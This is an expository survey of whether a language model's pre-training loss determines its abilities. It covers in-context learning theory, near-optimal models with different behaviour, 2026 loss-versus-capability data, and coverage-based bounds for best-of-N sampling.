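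The third part is to identify inductive biases that allow predictions about new tasks without reference to the loss. One proposed experiment would train a transformer adversarially so that it cannot learn from its prompt, and count how many examples this takes. It would then train a second transformer to imitate the first, and test whether the second can learn from its prompt. If it can, that would be good evidence that the architecture or the training method favours this ability, since the second transformer's training data would come from a model without it.

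The paper also suggests that non-identifiability may sometimes be an advantage. People rarely use language models just to predict text, so a model that minimises the loss might not be the most useful. Where the loss doesn't determine how a model behaves, a helpful bias can, without making predictions worse.

### Are any prompts really excluded?

Text from the internet follows almost no strict rules, unlike the language of a's and b's. It contains typing errors, random strings, broken code and nonsense that people quote on purpose. The string "abaa" must appear in it somewhere. Reizinger and colleagues accept that if every possible beginning has some probability, however small, only one set of next-token probabilities achieves the lowest loss, so functional non-identifiability disappears.

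Prompts absent from the training data are common. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, while the largest training sets contain a few times 10¹³ tokens. But a prompt missing from the training data may still have nonzero probability under the distribution that produced the data. For natural text, nobody can write down that distribution and check. Mészáros and colleagues concede that, for complex real data, even how to define an out-of-distribution prompt is not obvious, and the 2024 paper lists this among its open questions.

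The argument from excluded prompts is therefore exact for formal languages but only an idealisation for language models. The best reply is that a very small probability has almost the same effect as zero. Suppose that a prompt makes up one in 10¹⁵ of the beginnings in the source, and that a model's prediction after it is 20 bits worse than the best possible. This adds 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits to the KL divergence. In principle, the lowest loss would rule such a model out, but the difference is far too small to measure in any real training run. The argument then depends on ε-non-identifiability, which Reizinger and colleagues illustrate with in-context learning, rather than on the models having exactly the same loss.

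## May 2024: the argument from in-context learning

Reizinger and colleagues proved that, for a simplified kind of text, a model can come extremely close to the lowest possible loss and still be unable to learn from examples in its prompt.

GPT-3 can learn a task from examples in its prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", it gives its highest probability to "Polish". Its developers had not specifically trained it to do this, and ordinary text rarely lists unrelated people in this way. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed an explanation, and the 2024 proof starts from their model of text.

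### How a prompt reveals its task

A hidden Markov model, the kind of source that Liu and colleagues also used, moves through a chain of unseen states and emits a word from each. The probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Suppose each state is one person's name, nationality or occupation. In biographies, a name leads to the person's nationality 90% of the time and to their occupation 10%. In staff lists, these percentages are reversed.

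Xie and colleagues treat pre-training text as a mixture of such models, with each document generated by a single model, which they call a concept. Predicting this text well requires inferring the concept from the words so far, so the predictions adapt to the examples in the text. If half the documents are biographies, and a nationality follows a name 90% of the time in biographies and 10% of the time in other documents, the chance of a nationality after the first name is 50%. Once one name has led to a nationality, the odds are 9 to 1 that the document is a biography, and the chance of a nationality after the next name is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. After two such names, it is 89%.

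However, the prompt about Marie Curie is an odd biography, because it jumps from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi, where a real one would usually continue to Einstein's occupation. If such jumps are three times as common in staff lists as in biographies, each jump divides the odds of a biography by 3. Each example multiplies those odds by 9, so they still triple with every example. If the jumps were ten times as common, the odds would fall with every example, and longer prompts would give worse predictions.

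The main theorem of Xie and colleagues covers the case where the evidence within each example outweighs the misleading evidence from the joins. It shows that as the number of examples grows without limit, the most likely next word under the pre-training distribution becomes the right answer. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence while the joins stay the same. The theorem assumes that the prompt's concept is one of those in the pre-training text, and that the model matches the distribution of that text exactly.

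Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept or when the prompts used concepts missing from the training text.

### A nearly perfect model with the wrong answers

Let p be the distribution of the pre-training text. Reizinger and colleagues proved that for any ε > 0 and any large enough number of examples n, there is a distribution qₙ with KL(p‖qₙ) ≤ ε whose most likely answer to a prompt with n examples is wrong.

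The proof constructs qₙ by copying p and changing only the predictions that follow text in the shape of a prompt, with n examples of a fixed length, a delimiter such as a line break after each, and then an unfinished example. Suppose p gives the right answer a probability of 70% and the runner-up 20%. The proof replaces both with their average, 45%, and then moves a small amount from the right answer to the runner-up, leaving, for instance, 44% and 46%.

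Swapping the two probabilities would also produce a wrong answer, but the resulting increase in loss depends on their ratio and has no upper limit. With averaging, the right answer keeps at least about half its probability, so its loss rises by at most about ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

Text without the shape of a prompt adds nothing to the KL divergence, because p and qₙ agree on it. The total cost is therefore at most about 0.69 nats times the probability that a sequence from the source has this shape. Such a sequence needs delimiters in n particular places. If the chance that the next token is a delimiter never exceeds c, the probability of all n is at most cⁿ. Writing δ for the final difference between the two answers, 0.02 in the example, the bound is

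KL(p‖qₙ) ≤ ln( 2 / (1 − δ) ) × cⁿ.

Because c is below 1, enough examples will bring the cost below any ε.

The published proof has a small gap at this step. Its limit on c covers every concept except the prompt's own. Reizinger and colleagues leave that concept out because a single point in a continuous range of concepts has zero probability, but this reasoning fails for a finite list, such as the five concepts in the experiment. The gap is easy to close. Xie and colleagues also assume that, under the prompt's concept, any state can follow any other with some minimum probability, so the chance of a delimiter is below 1 for that concept too.

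With c = 0.5, n = 10 and a tiny δ, the total loss over a whole sequence rises by at most 0.69 / 1,024, or about 0.0007 nats. If each example has ten tokens, the sequence has 120 tokens with its delimiters, and the average loss per token rises by less than 0.000006 nats. Xie and colleagues reported their networks' losses to two decimal places, which would not show a difference a thousand times larger.

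### One altered model for each prompt length

The altered distribution is different for each number of examples, n. The one for ten examples, q₁₀, gives the wrong answer after exactly ten but is as good as the original, p, after nine or eleven. Reizinger and colleagues define an in-context learner as a model whose answers become correct as the number of examples grows without limit. If q₁₀ copies p at all other lengths, it meets that definition. Their proposition therefore shows that a near-perfect model can fail at any one sufficiently large n, but it does not show that a single fixed model can fail at every length.

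A small extension gives a stronger result. Apply the same change to every prompt with m or more examples, all in one model. The costs add up to at most about

ln 2 × (cᵐ + cᵐ⁺¹ + …) = ln 2 × cᵐ / (1 − c).

With c = 0.5 and m = 10, this is 0.0014 nats, only twice the figure for changing a single length. This fixed model gives wrong answers no matter how many more examples the prompt contains, so it fails the definition.

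It still handles prompts with up to nine examples correctly. If it failed from the first example onwards, the limit would rise to 0.69 nats, which is not negligible. Rarer delimiters would lower the limit, to 0.007 nats with c = 0.01. But the argument is strongest for long prompts, and people often give a model only a handful of examples.

The failure is also narrower than "no in-context learning" suggests. The altered model still strongly favours nationalities as answers, and only the order of the top two has changed. It gives the right one a probability of 44% and the wrong one 46%, so sampling would produce the right answer almost as often as the wrong one.

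### Would training find such a model?

A network would have to learn everything in the original distribution and then an exception for text that looks like a long prompt. The exception would not improve the fit to the data and would make the model's description longer, so ordinary training is very unlikely to produce it.

Reizinger and colleagues point out that real networks learn from prompts even though their loss is only close to the minimum, whereas theories such as that of Xie and colleagues assume an exact match. As with rule extrapolation, they attribute the difference to inductive bias. Their result is a valid criticism of proving something under the assumption of an exact match and then applying it to real models. It is weaker as an account of real training, because exceptions of this kind can be built by hand for almost any ability and any average over data. A general preference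 for simple functions, which statistical theorists such as Wilson already invoke, may be enough to rule them out.

The earlier experiment by Xie and colleagues is better evidence that the loss does not fully determine a network's behaviour, because ordinary training produced all the networks. These are the results for text with a vocabulary of 50 tokens and prompts with 64 examples, averaged over five training runs.

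| Network | Parameters | Loss on new text | In-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60.2% ± 5.7 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81.2% ± 7.1 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 84.7% ± 3.4 |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 95.8% ± 1.1 |

The two larger transformers have the same loss, but the difference in their accuracy is within the margin of error. The LSTM is a clearer case because its loss is slightly higher than theirs, yet its accuracy is at least 11 points better. Xie and colleagues suggest this may be because its design resembles a hidden Markov model. With a vocabulary of 150, all three networks scored between 98% and 99.2%, so the size of the effect depends on the text. All the networks could learn in context to some degree, and the one with by far the highest loss was the worst at it.

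### Measuring the loss on prompts

The altered model goes unnoticed only because the loss averages over all text. In the example with 70% and 20%, its loss on the final answer of ten-example prompts is 0.16 nats higher than the original's, and it answers 20% of them correctly instead of 70%. A few dozen of these prompts would be enough to detect the difference.

One statistical reply is to bound the error on prompts instead of the loss on pre-training text, as Reizinger and colleagues themselves recommend. But the choice of prompts then matters, since a test using prompts with at most nine examples would miss a model that fails with ten. Theorists have taken two main approaches, both of which rely on assumptions that ordinary pre-training does not obviously satisfy.

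### Theories that train on prompts

One route is to assume that the training data already consist of prompts. Li, Ildiz and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Algorithms*, treat a transformer as a learning algorithm that takes a list of examples and returns a prediction rule. Training uses T tasks with a sequence of n examples from each. The excess error on new sequences from those tasks is then of the order of

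√( number of parameters / nT ),

leaving out logarithms and constants. Every example counts as data, although the examples in a sequence all influence later predictions.

For this, Li and colleagues assume that the loss is bounded and changes smoothly with the prediction, and that the transformer is stable. Stability means that replacing one of m examples in a prompt changes the expected loss by at most K/m, for some constant K. They prove that transformers with limited weights are stable, but their value of K grows exponentially with the number of layers. For 12 layers, with their limit on the attention weights set to 1, K is about 1.3 billion, and the bound gives no useful guarantee until the training data include more than 10¹⁸ examples. They consider this growth acceptable because transformers are not very deep, but that judgement seems too generous. Their experiments are more encouraging,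 since the predictions of a GPT-2-style network became more stable as prompts grew longer.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) splits the error on such prompts exactly into two parts. The Bayes gap is how far the model's predictions are from those of the best possible predictor, which applies Bayes' rule to the examples. The posterior variance is the best predictor's remaining uncertainty about the task, and only more examples can reduce it. In the biography example, a model that predicted a nationality 75% of the time after one example, instead of 82%, would have a Bayes gap. Even the best predictor would still be uncertain about the type of document.

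The bound on the Bayes gap shrinks with more and longer training prompts. It holds when training and test prompts are regression problems from the same mixture of task types and the transformer gives every example equal attention. The analysis of the posterior variance makes no assumption about the network. Uncertainty about the type of task falls exponentially with more examples, leaving only the difficulty of the task itself. In experiments, a model with an ordinary GPT-2 architecture made predictions close to those of the best possible predictor after enough training.

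These theories would detect the altered model, because prompts are no longer rare in the data they average over. For the same reason, they do not explain how a model trained on web pages comes to learn from prompts. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) makes this criticism of theories that require training on structured prompts, and adds that real prompts often have no labelled examples.

### Theories that train on ordinary text

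Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, keep the mixture of concepts but, unlike Xie and colleagues, allow for imperfect pre-training and need only a finite number of examples. Given enough pre-training data and enough examples in the prompt, the model's error on each task in the mixture is, with high probability, close to the lowest achievable.

They assume that texts on either side of a delimiter are almost independent, that every token has some minimum probability in every context, and that every task has some minimum share of the pre-training text. They also assume that the tasks are clearly different from one another and that the right answers are clearly more likely than the alternatives.

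Wies and colleagues' most important assumption is that after every possible context, however rare, the trained model's probability for each next token is within a small margin of the true one. The altered model violates this assumption because it lowers the right answer's probability from 70% to 44%, so the two results do not conflict. But as Reizinger and colleagues showed, a low average loss does not guarantee that the assumption holds, because rare prompts barely affect the average.

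In *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoid this assumption and conclude that in-context learning emerges from generalisation. They derive PAC-Bayes bounds for a model trained on text about a sample of topics, covering both new text on those topics and text on new topics. But they assume that prompts come from the same distributions of topics and text as the training data. An unusual string of examples therefore counts for as little in their average as it does in pre-training, and the altered model would still score well on their measure. Their conclusion holds for prompts that resemble ordinary documents.

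Several later bounds separate pre-training error from uncertainty about the task. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) proves one in which the uncertainty shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, under conditions on how ambiguous each example is. The pre-training part contains the vocabulary size raised to the power of the query's length plus two, divided by the fourth root of the amount of training data. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a ten-token query, and ignoring constants, that part falls below 1 only with more than 10²²⁵ tokens of training data. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a bound with the same general structure.

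Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, extend the analysis to instructions that pre-training never paired with the intended task. In Indian English, for instance, "revert" can mean "reply", but a model may have seen it mainly in code, where it means "undo". If the examples keep adding evidence for the right task and the unfamiliar instruction misleads by only a fixed amount, enough examples will outweigh it. This result requires an assumption about how the model's predictions extend to such instructions. Tong and colleagues agree with Reizinger and colleagues that the pre-training distribution does not determine how they extend. Their bound therefore includes a separate term for the actual model's departure from the assumed behaviour.

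### Recognising a task and learning a new one

In most of these theories, examples help by identifying a task the model already knows. Wies and colleagues prove that their main result on identification holds even if the labels in the prompt are random. In the biography example, three names with the wrong nationalities would still suggest a biography. This fits experiments, cited in *Ghost in the Kernel*, in which random labels worked almost as well as correct ones. But the theorem does not cover tasks absent from the pre-training data, and Wies and colleagues acknowledge evidence that language models can learn such tasks.

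*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, reserves the term "true" in-context learning for success on new tasks and classes it as out-of-distribution generalisation. A common approach is to assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) relaxes this assumption by adding a penalty proportional to the distance between the old and new task distributions, so the penalty is small only if the new tasks resemble the old ones.

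Li and colleagues tested new tasks drawn from the training distribution, using linear regression problems with d input variables. Their theoretical bound depends on network size, but in the experiments the error hardly changed between networks whose parameter counts differed by up to a factor of 64. The error depended on d²/T, where T is the number of training tasks, so doubling the number of variables required four times as many training tasks, along with twice as many examples in each prompt. They suspect that training favours a particular algorithm among the many that fit the training tasks, but leave the proof to future work.

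## 2024 to 2026: whether the loss is at its minimum, and what it predicts

Reizinger and colleagues claim that language models have reached the saturation regime, where many different models share the lowest possible test loss. In May 2024 nobody could check this for real text, because the minimum loss was unknown. It is still unknown, but the losses OpenAI published in November 2026 show that its 2024 models were some way above it.

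### How far the models of 2024 were from the floor

OpenAI tests its base models, which have only been through pre-training, on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of their training data. GPT-4o, released in the same month as the position paper, has a loss of about 0.904 on this code, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The OpenAI model that began solving open problems in mathematics has a loss of about 0.76.

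A model's loss can't be lower than the entropy of its source, unless the test text happens to be easier to predict than usual. The minimum loss is therefore no higher than about 0.76, and GPT-4o's loss was at least 0.14 above it. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4o typically gave the right token about 13% less probability than the newer model does.

Most of this improvement is recent. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall of 0.14 would take more than six years at the earlier rate and about eleven months at the later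 one.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A loss can stop falling before it reaches its floor if the developer stops finding ways to lower it, and that is what happened here. OpenAI attributes the fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to AI automating the work. A pseudonymous forum user, gw (2026), similarly suggests in *gw's Shortform* that two years of delayed research and spare computing power produced results all at once.

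There are some doubts about the measurements. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and losses per token are not comparable if the tokens differ. Starting the comparison from GPT-4o avoids that change. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured the loss, and adds that the test set is small. But Microsoft tested its own model, MAI-2 Base, on the same code with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, which makes it less likely that the low losses come from something peculiar to OpenAI's newer models, such as training on similar code from the company.

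### Whether the argument needs saturation

Taken literally, the claim that language models have reached the lowest possible loss is false for this code. The argument about prompts that the source never produces still holds, because such prompts add nothing to any model's loss. A weaker form of the argument about in-context learning also holds. It requires two models with similar losses, but those losses can be at any level.

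The further the loss is above its minimum, the more models with the same loss can differ. The loss is an average, so an excess of 0.14 nats per token can arise in many ways. A model's predictions might be slightly worse than the best possible ones on every token, or they might match the best possible ones on 99% of tokens and be 14 nats worse on the remaining 1%. Being 14 nats worse means giving the right token about a millionth of the probability it should have. Two models that fail on 1% of tokens in this way could fail on completely different subjects and still have the same loss.

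The new figures do weaken the comparison with image classifiers. Those networks already classified all their training images correctly, whereas the loss of language models could still fall, and their abilities grew as it fell. A lower loss may explain part of the difference between one generation of models and the next.

Even so, a generalisation bound would not supply that explanation, because it limits only the generalisation gap, which is already tiny in models trained for one or a few passes over their text. If OpenAI's models were trained this way, nearly all of the fall from 0.904 to 0.76 came from a smaller approximation gap.

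### Abilities that appear as the loss falls

The most direct evidence that the loss matters for ability comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them at many points during training. Plotted against the loss, the test scores for all three sizes fell on nearly the same curve. A small model trained for a long time did about as well as a large one trained briefly, provided their losses were equal.

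On some of the harder tests, including school mathematics problems and the exam questions of a benchmark called MMLU, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Their scores then began to rise. (This threshold applies to that training text and tokenizer, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's figures.)

A threshold of this kind can come from the way a test awards marks. Suppose a solution has 20 tokens and earns no marks if any of them is wrong. A model that gets each token right 95% of the time solves 36% of the problems, and one that gets each right 99% of the time solves 82%, although the loss falls by only 0.04 nats per token. But Du and colleagues found thresholds on exam questions even with measures that give partial credit, so marking does not explain all of them.

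Du and colleagues' result seems to contradict the experiments in which models with equal losses had different abilities, but they used the same architecture, data and training method throughout. If those factors determine which low-loss model training produces, their effect was much the same in every run, and loss was the main thing left to vary. Liu and colleagues did find that larger networks had an advantage at equal loss, but it was only 2 percentage points on the most realistic of their three sources, which would be hard to see on a plot of benchmark scores.

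Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, found a similar relation among models from many developers. They compared how well 31 public models predicted recent text with the models' average scores on benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. They measured prediction in bits per character so that differences between tokenizers would not matter. The relation was nearly linear, with a correlation of about −0.95.

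OpenAI relies on this kind of relation when it treats the loss as a measure of general intelligence. It expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in ability as the loss approaches its floor. If the floor were 0.70, going from 0.91 to 0.88 would remove a seventh of the excess loss, while going from 0.76 to 0.73 would remove half. This is a plausible reason for the expectation, but nobody can test it properly without knowing the floor.

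The mathematical results that appeared at a loss of 0.76 are also weaker evidence than they seem. Mowshowitz objects that almost everything about these models improves over time, so loss could fall while mathematics improves without one causing the other. OpenAI predicts that further transformative abilities will appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Such a prediction helps with planning safety work but explains little about any particular ability.

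### From the loss to a test score

Developers would like to know how well a large model will do on a test before they pay to train it. A common method is to use small models to predict the large model's loss from its size and the amount of training text, and then to predict its test score from that loss. The first step usually works well, but the second is much less reliable.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that scores on a task followed a simple law closely in only 39% of cases. In the other cases, scores might jump suddenly, get worse or show no clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment, such as using a different text to measure the loss, could alter the trend completely. A sudden jump is compatible with Du and colleagues' thresholds, but a forecast based on small models that have not reached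 the threshold would still miss it.

A model's loss can improve without its score on a multiple-choice test improving. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong answer 6%, with the rest going to continuations that are not among the options, so it chooses correctly. After more training, it gives the right answer 20% and the wrong one 25%. Its loss on the right answer has fallen by one bit, but it now chooses wrongly. Predicting the score requires knowing how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change, and the loss on correct text does not measure those separately.

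Averaging over many questions removes some of this noise. This helps explain why Huang and colleagues found a strong relation for average scores while Lourie and colleagues found many failures on individual tasks. Both findings can hold because they concern different quantities.

Researchers can also leave out the loss and fit test scores directly to the computing power C used in training. One simple law of this kind is

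−ln(accuracy) = A × C^(−α),

where A and α are constants estimated from small models. Suppose that accuracy is 40% with a certain amount of computing power and 55% with ten times as much. The left-hand side falls from 0.92 to 0.60, or by about 35%. If it falls by the same proportion again, another tenfold increase will bring accuracy to 68%. This avoids adding the error of one forecast to the error of another. But if a direct law works, that is evidence that ability grows predictably when developers enlarge models in a consistent way. It is not evidence that the lower loss produces the ability.

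The choice of training data makes the loss even harder to interpret. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models, combining model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public collections of training text from the same years. They chose not to compare the models by their loss on one fixed text, because that would favour models whose training data resembled the text, whatever their other abilities.

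Patel and Han instead used average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, and accepted that these were noisier. At the largest scale they tested, better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better model designs. Developers have therefore learned, among other things, which text to train on since 2019, and the loss on a single dataset may be a poor measure of that progress.

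### The same loss after different training

After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to improve it at tasks such as programming and science problems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to OpenAI on behalf of Anthropic, another leading developer. Kaplan calls the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but points out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

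Anthropic compared published losses with scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale because individual benchmarks tend to become too easy within one to three years. IT之家 gives these figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
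| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but comes third. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, with scores of 130, 133 and 140.

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to work through a problem in writing before answering, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. The company acknowledges that this greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its loss. Lorica (2026) also attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are not reasoning models, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher.

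These figures are good evidence that pre-training loss does not determine what a finished model can do. They are much weaker evidence for Reizinger and colleagues' view that pre-trained models with equal losses have different hidden properties. OpenAI trained GPT-4o and o3 differently after pre-training, and that alone could explain the 22-point gap between them, even if they started from identical base models. The gap therefore does not have to come from inductive bias in pre-training.

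Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow a broader comparison. In November 2026, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, analysed 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula of the form

capability score = a + b × loss of the base model + c × release date,

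and found that it accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The estimate of c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. If two models had base models with the same loss and one came out a year later, the later one would therefore score about 7 points higher on average. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of that rate remained when the loss stayed fixed.

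The 90% figure is for the loss and the release date together, so it does not show how well the loss alone predicts scores. Release date stands in for whatever changed over those 18 months. Better reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, but the date would also reflect improvements in pre-training that the loss does not measure.

Ivanov's study answers one objection to OpenAI's choice of test data. Ord had pointed out that newer models train on more code, so a test on code might exaggerate their progress. Ivanov measured the loss on code, on web pages and on a miscellaneous collection, all more recent than the models' training data. The three measurements agreed closely, and the choice among them made little difference to the result. Ivanov is unsure whether the findings carry over to the closed models of the leading companies.

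On this evidence, the relation Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 needs a correction for reasoning models. Loss still helps predict ability when models differ greatly in size, but a forecast that ignores later training will underestimate newer models. The later results do not contradict the finding of Du and colleagues, which was about pre-trained models that shared one training method.

The difference matters in practice because OpenAI proposes that developers agree on limits to how far they lower the loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Ivanov estimates that a fixed limit could at most halve the pace of progress, if the trend in open-weight models holds elsewhere. Developers could also get around a limit by making the loss artificially high. Ivanov's extreme example is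 a model that gives zero probability to any text containing the letter Z. Its loss is infinite, but there is no limit to how capable it could otherwise be. A low loss is therefore not strictly necessary for ability either, although no known method produces highly capable models without first achieving one.

### Strong correlation and equal-loss differences together

The loss can predict ability very well across models of very different sizes and yet be useless for choosing between two similar ones. Suppose two developers each train models of four sizes. They use different training methods, but their models reach the same loss at each size.

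| Size | Loss | Score with method A | Score with method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.8 | 20 | 28 |
| Medium | 2.5 | 35 | 43 |
| Large | 2.2 | 50 | 58 |
| Very large | 1.9 | 65 | 73 |

Across all eight models, the correlation between loss and score is −0.97, slightly stronger than the one Huang and colleagues found. The loss alone is enough to predict every score to within 4 points. But for any two models of the same size, the loss doesn't indicate which is better, even though method B always scores 8 points higher.

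When two models have nearly equal losses, the one with the lower loss can even score worse. With method A, every fall of 0.1 in the loss adds 5 points, so a model with a loss of 2.15 would score 52.5. It would predict text better than method B's large model, which has a loss of 2.2, but score 5.5 points lower. To match that model's score, method A would need a loss 0.16 below method B's.

The correlation depends heavily on which models one compares. With the same two methods and the same relation between loss and score, it would weaken to −0.39 if the four sizes had losses only 0.03 apart instead of 0.3. A correlation across models of very different sizes therefore cannot show that the loss determines how a model behaves, nor can a difference between two models of equal loss show that the loss is uninformative.

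Reizinger and colleagues' argument applies to comparisons along a row of the table, where both models have the same loss and something else must explain the 8-point difference. It does not apply down a column, because the loss falls as the score rises by 45 points. The case for treating the loss as the main driver of progress depends on comparisons down the column, but the lower loss need not be what raises the score. Larger models differ from smaller ones in other ways, which might produce both the lower loss and the higher score.

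How much the rows matter in practice depends on how much training methods vary. Du and colleagues kept the method fixed and saw almost no difference between models of equal loss. Ivanov's figures, which span several companies and years, suggest differences large enough to account for about half of recent progress, but those figures include the effects of reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of pre-training, researchers would have to take base models with equal losses from different training methods and give them all the same reinforcement learning. Earlier fine-tuning experiments on equal-loss models came close to this, but used much smaller networks and simpler tasks.

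## 2025 to 2026: statistical theory aimed at quantities other than the loss

If the loss doesn't determine a model's abilities, theorists can try to bound the abilities directly. Reizinger and colleagues recommended this in 2024, and several groups have since bounded quantities such as task accuracy and the rate of false statements.

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case that statistical theory works when applied to the right quantity. They start from evidence that critics of the loss also use, including experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Springer and colleagues. Instead of the loss, they study whether a model gives good responses enough probability for one to appear within N attempts.

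Repeated attempts are useful when a program can check the answers. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses and the program keeps the best one. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that a model's success at best-of-N sampling also indicates how well it will do after reinforcement learning.

### The coverage profile

Let p(y | x) be the probability that the source gives response y to prompt x, and let q(y | x) be the model's probability for the same response. The coverage profile is

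Cov_N = P( p(y | x) / q(y | x) ≥ N ),

where both the prompt and the response come from the source. It is the share of the source's responses to which the model gives no more than 1/N of the probability they should have. Despite the name, a low value is good.

Cov_N is how often ln(p/q) reaches ln N, so it describes the tail of a distribution whose mean is the KL divergence.

Two models can have the same mean log loss and very different tails. Suppose that every response from the source is correct. On every prompt, model A gives each correct response half its proper probability and assigns the other half to wrong answers. Model B matches the source exactly on 90% of prompts, but on the other 10% gives each correct response only 1/1,024 of its proper probability. Both models have a KL divergence of ln 2 from the source, since 0.1 × ln 1,024 = ln 2.

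| Model | KL divergence (nats) | Cov₁₆ | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0% | 50% | 99.998% |
| B | 0.69 | 10% | 90% | 90.2% |

Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is enough for best-of-N sampling to work. If Cov_M is at most one half, then 2M ln(1/ε) attempts bring the model's success rate to within Cov_M + ε of the rate the source achieves in one attempt. For example, if Cov₁₀ is 3% and ε is 1%, 93 attempts guarantee a success rate no more than 4 percentage points below the source's.

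Chen and colleagues also call coverage necessary, but in a weaker sense. For any model, there is some task on which N attempts fall short by at least half of Cov_2N. On other tasks, a model with poor coverage may do well, such as by solving equations correctly with working that the source would rarely write. They acknowledge this and suggest a version of coverage for reasoning tasks that counts only the final answer.

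### Why a low loss is not enough for long responses

A low KL divergence does limit the coverage profile:

Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1 + 1/N).

With a KL divergence of 0.69 nats and N = 1,024, the limit is 11.7%. The true value is 10% for model B, which is close to the limit, and zero for model A.

This KL divergence is summed over all the tokens in a response, so the guarantee weakens as responses get longer. If a model is 0.01 nats per token above the lowest possible loss, the total is 1 nat for 100 tokens and 10 nats for 1,000. To guarantee that Cov_N is at most 10%, N would have to be about 60,000 for the shorter response and 7 × 10⁴³ for the longer one.

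Better training cannot always prevent this growth. Chen and colleagues construct a class of models with a single parameter. They show that, for any method that picks one of these models after seeing n training responses of H tokens each, there is a source in the class for which the chosen model has at least a 25% chance of having a KL divergence of at least H/4n.

They use a biased coin to show that coverage can be good even when the KL divergence is very large. Suppose that the coin lands heads 1% of the time, and a model estimates this chance as the share of heads in 100 tosses. There is a 37% chance that no heads appear, and then the model gives heads a probability of zero. Its KL divergence is infinite in that case, because the term for heads contains ln(0.01/0). But Cov_N is only 1% for every N above 1, because the model is badly wrong only about an outcome that occurs 1% of the time.

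With 2,000 tosses, there is about a 99% chance that the estimate is more than half the true value, in which case Cov₂ is zero. The KL divergence averaged over all possible samples is still infinite, because a sample without heads is always possible. A language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but it can come close, and a long response multiplies many small probabilities.

### Why the best-fitting model has good coverage

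Suppose there are M possible models, one of which is the source itself, and training picks the one that gives n training responses the highest probability. If a model has a high Cov_N, it will probably give far too little probability to many of the training responses. Each of these greatly lowers the probability it gives the data as a whole, so it is unlikely to fit the data better than the source does. By a standard argument, the chance that it does is at most e^(−n·Cov_N·(1 − 1/√N)²/2).

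The union bound then works as it did for error rates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model that training picks satisfies

Cov_N ≤ 2 (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / ( n (1 − 1/√N)² ).

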